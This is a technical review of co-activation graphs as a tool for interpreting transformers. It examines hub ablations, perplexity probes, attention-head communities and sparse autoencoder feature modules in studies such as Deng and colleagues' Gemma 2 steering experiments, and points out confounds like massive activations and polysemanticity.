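A transformer stores a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a small fully connected network, the MLP, processes each token separately. Researchers have used single entries of the hidden state (hidden dimensions), MLP neurons and whole attention heads as graph nodes.

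An MLP neuron has its own nonlinear function, so it is a distinct step in the computation, whereas a hidden dimension is only one coordinate of the hidden state. With small changes to the normalisation, one could rotate the coordinates, adjust the learned weights to match, and get a model with the same outputs but different correlations. For example, two uncorrelated hidden dimensions with variances of 4 and 1 would have a correlation of 0.6 after a 45-degree rotation, which is twice Horta's threshold. Edges between hidden dimensions therefore depend partly on a choice of coordinates that has no effect on what the model does.

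Researchers also have to decide whether each row of the activation table represents a token or a whole text. To get one row per text, they can average over its tokens or take a single token. Suppose a tenth of the texts are about finance, and each text has 100 tokens. In each finance text, one neuron fires on five tokens, such as "bank", and another fires equally strongly on five different tokens, such as "loan". Neither fires anywhere else. With one row per token, their correlation is −0.005, because they never fire together. With text averages, it is 1. Averages are more useful for studying topics, while token rows are better for studying what the model does at a particular word.

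Like the taxi's states, tokens from one text aren't independent observations, because neighbouring tokens share a subject and a style. The usual formula for sampling error therefore underestimates the error in a graph built from one text.

### Text classifiers and the BERT study

Weil and colleagues follow Horta's original method most closely. They studied two transformers that classify text, one they built themselves and BERT, a widely used pretrained model. In their graphs, the nodes are the hidden units of each encoder layer, and the edges are correlations between the units' activations. They used the graphs to find clusters of classes with related meanings, and report that the networks more often misclassified one class as another when the two were more similar in the graph.

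This agrees with Horta's results for handwritten digits and clothes, and it has the same alternative explanation. Texts about related subjects share many words, which could produce both the similar activations and the errors. BERT had also learned a great deal about words before it was trained to classify, so its hidden units might group related classes even without that training. One could test this by building the graph from the pretrained model, with the true labels as class nodes, and checking whether the clusters become clearer after training on the task. As with image classifiers, the graph should also predict errors better than the correlations between class scores do.

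A model that generates text has no comparable classes. It outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, which contains 50,257 tokens in GPT-2. A researcher could add these tokens as nodes, but "the" or "ing" doesn't name a concept the way "truck" does. The meaning of the nodes then has to come from something else, such as the subject of the text, how well the model predicted the text, or descriptions that another language model wrote.

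### Neurons with several meanings

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that is active in several contexts with distinct meanings. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves many neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* adds that a neuron's contribution to these features depends on the context, so the learned weights don't reveal a fixed role for the neuron.

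A simple model shows how this blurs a co-activation graph. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of $k$ unrelated signals of equal variance, one for each concept it serves. If two such neurons share one concept, their correlation is

$$r = \frac{1}{k}$$

If two neurons each respond equally to four concepts and share one of them, their correlation is 0.25, so a threshold of 0.3 removes the edge even though they share a concept. Polysemantic neurons can also create misleading paths. If $u$ responds only to cooking, $v$ only to tax law, and $p$ equally to both, then $p$ correlates at 0.71 with each. The path from $u$ to $v$ through $p$ makes $p$ look like an important link between the two subjects, even if the model never combines them.

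Shared concepts can also cancel out, because hidden dimensions, unlike ReLU outputs, can take negative values. If one dimension is the sum of two concepts and another is the first minus the second, they share both concepts but can have a correlation of zero. A community of polysemantic neurons can still help predict what a model will do, but giving it a single name would be risky.

### The size of the graph

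Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, tested models up to Qwen2.5-14B, a moderately sized open model. It has 5,120 hidden dimensions per layer, so the correlation matrix for one layer covers about 13 million distinct pairs of dimensions.

The model's 48 layers have a total of 245,760 hidden dimensions, which form about 30 billion pairs. At four bytes per pair, one graph of the whole model would take 121 gigabytes. Zheng and colleagues build a separate graph for each of about 10,000 texts, which would take 1.2 petabytes if every graph covered the whole model. They analyse one layer at a time, so their graphs don't show how neurons in different layers relate. The same model has 13,824 MLP neurons per layer, and a graph of the MLP neurons in all 48 layers would have about 220 billion pairs.

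### Predicting how well a model reads a text

Zheng and colleagues compute the Pearson correlation between every two hidden dimensions of a layer over the tokens of one text, usually between 256 and 1,024 tokens. They then try to predict from this graph how well the model predicts the text. Their measure is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

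Zheng and colleagues trained small models, called probes, to estimate the perplexity from a list of correlations. They used 80% of the texts for training and the rest for testing. The baseline probe receives activations instead of correlations. The table gives the $R^2$ of each probe.

| Model | Activations, linear probe | Activations, MLP probe | Graph, linear probe | Graph, MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
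| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The graph's advantage is large and appears in all three families of models. Predictions were almost as good after Zheng and colleagues removed 90% of the edges, and $R^2$ was still above 0.6 when they kept only 1%. The graphs also did better, though by a smaller margin, at predicting when an artwork mentioned in a text was released and where a place is located. For the artworks, the MLP probe's $R^2$ rose from between 0.32 and 0.46 to between 0.53 and 0.54.

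The comparison gives the graph an advantage, however, because the graph probe for Pythia-160M receives about 590,000 numbers from a correlation matrix, while the activation probe receives 768 from an averaged hidden state. Correlations also reflect how activations vary over the text, which an average discards. A stricter baseline would also give the activation probe each neuron's variance.

Text length may be another shortcut. Correlations between unrelated neurons scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06 for 256 tokens and 0.03 for 1,024, so a probe could estimate a text's length from the typical size of its weak correlations. Language models usually predict longer texts better because they have more context. Using texts of equal length would rule out this shortcut.

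Even if the advantage holds up, it supports only the first half of Horta's hypothesis, that correlations contain information about what a network does. The probes use individual correlations as inputs, without communities or centrality scores. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet identified modularity or small-world structure in these graphs.

They also trained a probe to detect hallucinations, using 817 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark with true and false answers. The probe was up to 9.73 percentage points more accurate than the best methods based on activations. But the researchers supplied the answers, so the test shows that the correlations change when the model reads a false statement. It doesn't show whether the graph changes in the same way when the model makes up a false answer itself.

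### Switching off the hubs

Zheng and colleagues used one graph measure, the degree of each node. They averaged the graphs of all texts for two Qwen2.5 models and took the 50 hidden dimensions with the highest degree as hubs. Nearly 40 of these were also hubs in the graph of every text. The researchers interpret this as a default network, like the set of brain regions whose connections stay much the same across tasks.

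They then set 1% of the hidden dimensions in a middle layer to zero and tested five Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Removing random dimensions lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the hubs lowered it by 45.4%, 57.5%, 61.6%, 66.6% and 69.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. Removing the hubs also lowered accuracy more than removing the dimensions with the highest activations.

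Horta's removal experiment lacked this comparison, and centrality does better in it. But the drop probably grows with model size only because larger models start with higher scores. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. If the drops are relative to the original scores, they would take models that started at 46%, 59%, 65%, 75% and 83% down to exactly 25%, and those starting scores are roughly what one would expect from these models. All five apparently fell to chance, so the hubs are necessary for the models to work at all, which makes them a poor explanation of any particular ability.

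The stable hubs may also just be a result of massive activations, which are values far larger than the rest that many language models produce at a few fixed hidden dimensions, often on the first token of any text. Suppose two otherwise unrelated dimensions are both 50 standard deviations above their usual values on the first of 500 tokens. That one token gives them a correlation of 0.83. Such dimensions would be hubs in every graph, and setting them to zero would badly disrupt later layers. Zheng and colleagues' comparison with highly active dimensions is some evidence against this explanation, since those dimensions should have included many of the hubs. Better tests would be to recompute the graphs without the first token, or to replace the hubs with their average values instead of zero.

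The low end of the ranking is more useful in practice, because it can guide pruning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the 10% of dimensions with the lowest degree reduced accuracy by 2.86%. With 25% removed, the model still had an accuracy of over 51%, compared with 30% for WANDA, an established pruning method. Most removals in the earlier image experiments were not compared with an established method, so this is better evidence that degree can help with pruning.

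### Functional networks without edges

*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) finds groups of MLP neurons without drawing edges. It uses independent component analysis, a standard method for brain scans, which treats each neuron's activity as a mixture of hidden signals:

$$x_i(t) = \sum_k A_{ik}\,s_k(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on token $t$. The method looks for signals $s_k$ that are statistically independent. The neurons with large weights $A_{ik}$ form the functional network for signal $k$. A neuron can have large weights for several signals, so this method suits polysemantic neurons better than Louvain does.

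Masking certain key networks, which typically contained less than 2% of the neurons, significantly impaired the language models. When the researchers instead kept only the key networks, performance rose step by step as they added others. Zheng and colleagues' random removals suggest that a language model can lose 1% of its units with little harm, but they removed hidden dimensions rather than MLP neurons. The fairest comparison for a key network is an equal number of equally active neurons from the same layers.

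*FNF* (2026) uses the same decomposition to test whether two language models belong to the same family, for example because one developer copied the other's model. Neurons in one model have no natural counterparts in another, but the signals $s_k$ can be compared directly if both models process the same text. Similar signals would be evidence of common origin, but they wouldn't explain what either model does with them.

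*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) studies parts larger than neurons, such as attention heads and feedforward blocks, through a network that also includes data sets and cognitive skills. ChatGPT 3.5 helped match the skills to data sets, and the weight of a link between the two is the number of matched skills. These links are not correlations between activations, so the network isn't a co-activation graph in the strict sense. The skill labels describe the data sets, and one data set can involve several skills. If memory and language always appear in the same data sets, the network can't show which of them a module supports.

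### Communities of attention heads

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) contains the strictest tests of communities in language models. The nodes are attention heads. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu records the largest share of attention that a head gives to any single token, then scores the head $+1$ if this share is above the head's own median and $-1$ otherwise. A score of $+1$ means that the head is focusing more than usual on one token, whichever token that is.

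The edges come from an Ising model, which estimates how each head's score depends on all the others at once:

$$\ln\frac{P(s_i=+1)}{P(s_i=-1)} = 2h_i + 2\sum_j J_{ij}s_j$$

The coupling $J_{ij}$ is similar to a partial correlation. Spectral clustering then groups the heads by the absolute values of the couplings. For each test, Xu chooses one group, partly using known head types, switches it off, and compares the damage with that from switching off five random sets, each with the same number of heads as the group. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a positive change in loss means worse predictions.

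| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 |
| OLMoE, natural, one group of texts | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 |

Xu counts the first four as passes, though the second only weakly. For Pythia on natural text, the change in loss was negligible, but accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1% and the score of the correct token fell by 3 units. Xu suggests that later layers partly make up for the missing heads.

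The large differences on natural text may partly reflect which layers the heads are in. OLMo's ten heads are all in the first two layers, where damage affects every later layer, while the protocol draws the random heads from the whole model. In the two synthetic tests, where the random heads came from the same layers as the group, the group was only about two standard deviations worse than random. Five random sets are also too few for strong claims, because a group no different from random would do more damage than all five one time in six.

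The synthetic tests are also weak evidence of how OLMo does the tasks, because they remove heads from a model that could hardly do them even when intact. The intact model was right on only 1% of the examples, and its loss of 9.47 means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 13,000.

The last row shows that a community can be statistically real without being a functional part of the model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of 64 small networks per layer. Over all the natural texts, the clusters were unrelated to the known head types. Xu then divided the texts into four groups by their routing and found clusters in one group that matched the head types better than those from ten random divisions. Yet removing the chosen community improved the model's predictions, and improved them even more on texts outside the group,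 where the loss fell by 1.25.

Xu also tracked the heads during training. The heads that came to attend to the start of the text became important about 2 billion training tokens before that attention pattern formed. At one point, another type of head had a sharp attention pattern but no measurable function. This is a problem for any graph whose edges depend on attention patterns, because what a head attends to can differ from what it contributes.

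### Graphs of sparse autoencoder features

Since neurons are often polysemantic, some researchers use the features of a sparse autoencoder as nodes instead. The autoencoder turns a hidden state $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, then rebuilds the hidden state as $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so only a few features are active on each token. In the earlier example, the autoencoder could in principle give cooking and tax law separate features, which would remove the misleading path through $p$.

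Because features are usually inactive, researchers often score two features by how many active tokens they share. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) uses the Jaccard similarity, computed from the tokens on which each feature is active rather than from shared neighbours. If one feature is active on 100 tokens, another on 50, and both on 40, their similarity is $40/110 = 0.36$. The study draws an edge between two features if their similarity is above 0.1, and colours the communities of features that were active for a given prompt.

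Common features pass the threshold by chance more easily than rare ones. If two unrelated features are each active on a share $p$ of tokens, their expected similarity is about $p/(2-p)$. This is 0.005 for features active on 1% of tokens, but it exceeds the 0.1 threshold for features active on more than 18%, so unrelated features would get an edge. The study also estimated how much changing one feature would change another and found that this effect was only weakly related to the correlation between them. It concludes that the graph often points to causal relations but is primarily correlational.

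Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model to feature activations, a method Xu adapted to attention heads. According to Xu, they recover groups of features that correspond to continuous concepts such as age, colour, temperature and the days of the week. They check whether the features in a group together reproduce the geometry of the concept, which tests what the group represents rather than what the model uses it for.

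### Turning China into Nigeria

Some feature graphs have passed a causal test. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a graph for each prompt they gave to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A typical prompt states the capitals of three countries and then asks for a fourth. The autoencoders have 16,384 features per layer, so the researchers kept only those among the five most active on at least one token. They connected features in neighbouring layers whose correlation over the prompt exceeded 0.9, and removed features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large text corpus. The remaining graph splits into disconnected components, each of which is a candidate module.

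Usually only two or three pieces had much effect when the researchers switched them off. Asked about China's capital, the model originally answered Beijing with a probability of 97%. With the "China" piece removed, its top answer was Madrid at 39%, followed by Warsaw and Rome, which are still capitals but not China's. Removing the "capital" piece produced a mixture of "the", "China" and "Beijing".

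Deng and colleagues then switched off one piece and amplified another. With the "China" piece off and the "Nigeria" piece amplified, the model named English as the language of China. The table shows how often the answer changed as expected. The concept is the country, word or verb, and the relation is what the model is asked about it, such as a country's language.

| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
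|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The low scores for verbs come mainly from synonyms, antonyms and the past tense, where changing the relation never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that a model can't produce a synonym just by promoting a fixed set of tokens, since the right synonym depends on the word and the context.

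Removing the pieces usually left other abilities intact. With the country pieces removed, the model still translated 93% of the words correctly and made no mistakes with verbs. The verb pieces were much less specific, and removing them lowered accuracy on the country facts to 73%.

For countries, switching a group on or off changes the output largely as you would expect from its name. The name doesn't come from the published feature descriptions, which another language model wrote. None of the descriptions for the Spain pieces mentioned Spain, and some features for the word "beautiful" were described as being about Scotland. Deng and colleagues chose the country pieces based on how removing them changed the answer, and combined several pieces for the other tasks. This selection makes success more likely, although they tested the pieces with differently worded prompts.

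They also compared the country pieces with the single most influential feature for each concept or relation. That feature alone achieved 83%, 83% and 75%, so most of the effect is available without a graph, and the groups add between 10 and 15 percentage points. That gain could come from changing more features rather than from choosing them by co-activation, so a fairer comparison would use an equal number of the most influential features.

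The prompts are also so short that the correlations may show little more than which features are active on the same token. Two features that are active only on the same single token have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they respond to. If one of them is equally active on a second token, their correlation over 32 tokens falls to 0.70, and the edge disappears. The country's name appears only once in the prompt, so the "China" piece may be little more than a list of rare features that are active on the word "China". One could select those features directly, without computing correlations, and see whether steering works equally well.

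This would also help explain why eight of the ten country pieces begin in the first layer, where features mostly reflect the word itself. The relation pieces lie mostly in the last quarter to half of the network. Their position is harder to explain by the prompt's wording and fits the idea that the model handles relations later.

### Whether features cure the blurring

Features reduce the blurring but don't remove it. Deng and colleagues take the mismatched descriptions as a sign that some features are still polysemantic. Their graph of rare features is easier to read partly because their filter leaves out the common ones, but the model's text became incoherent when they switched those common features off.

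Autoencoders can also hide co-activation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two true features always occur together, training for reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. The autoencoder may merge them into one, and the strongest co-activation in the model would then appear as a single node instead of an edge. An autoencoder may also split one concept into several features. Because training penalises activity, these near-duplicates may fire on mostly different tokens, so the graph would show no edge between features that mean almost the same thing.

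Massive activations also complicate co-activation graphs built from sparse autoencoder features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides each feature's contribution into a part along the dominant direction of the activations and a part perpendicular to it. Removing only the perpendicular part of the 50 most influential features accounted for 71% to 107% of their total effect on the loss, depending on the model. Values above 100% are possible because the effects don't simply add up. Most of these features' effect therefore comes from outside the dominant direction. If two features fire together mainly because both help to reconstruct that direction, the edge between them is weak evidence of a shared effect.

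Most importantly, the features depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Two autoencoders for the same layer can learn different features if they start from different random weights. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) cites Paulo and Belrose as finding that ReLU autoencoders learn more consistent features across random starts than some of the newer TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. Results also depend on the kind of dictionary. When Deng and colleagues repeated the translation task with transcoders, steering succeeded only about 27% of the time.

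*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a way to test whether this matters for causal claims, using an image encoder. It matches each feature with one from a second autoencoder that started from another random seed, removes each in turn, and compares the effects:

$$\delta = g(h-a) - g(h)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $a$ is the feature's contribution to it, and $g$ is the rest of the encoder. Where one feature has split into several, the method can replace it with a combination of up to eight features from the second autoencoder, which it chooses using different images from those used for scoring. The same test would suit Deng's modules. If a second autoencoder produced a "China" group from different features, and removing it still changed the model's output from Beijing to Madrid, the group would belong to the language model rather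 than to one particular autoencoder.
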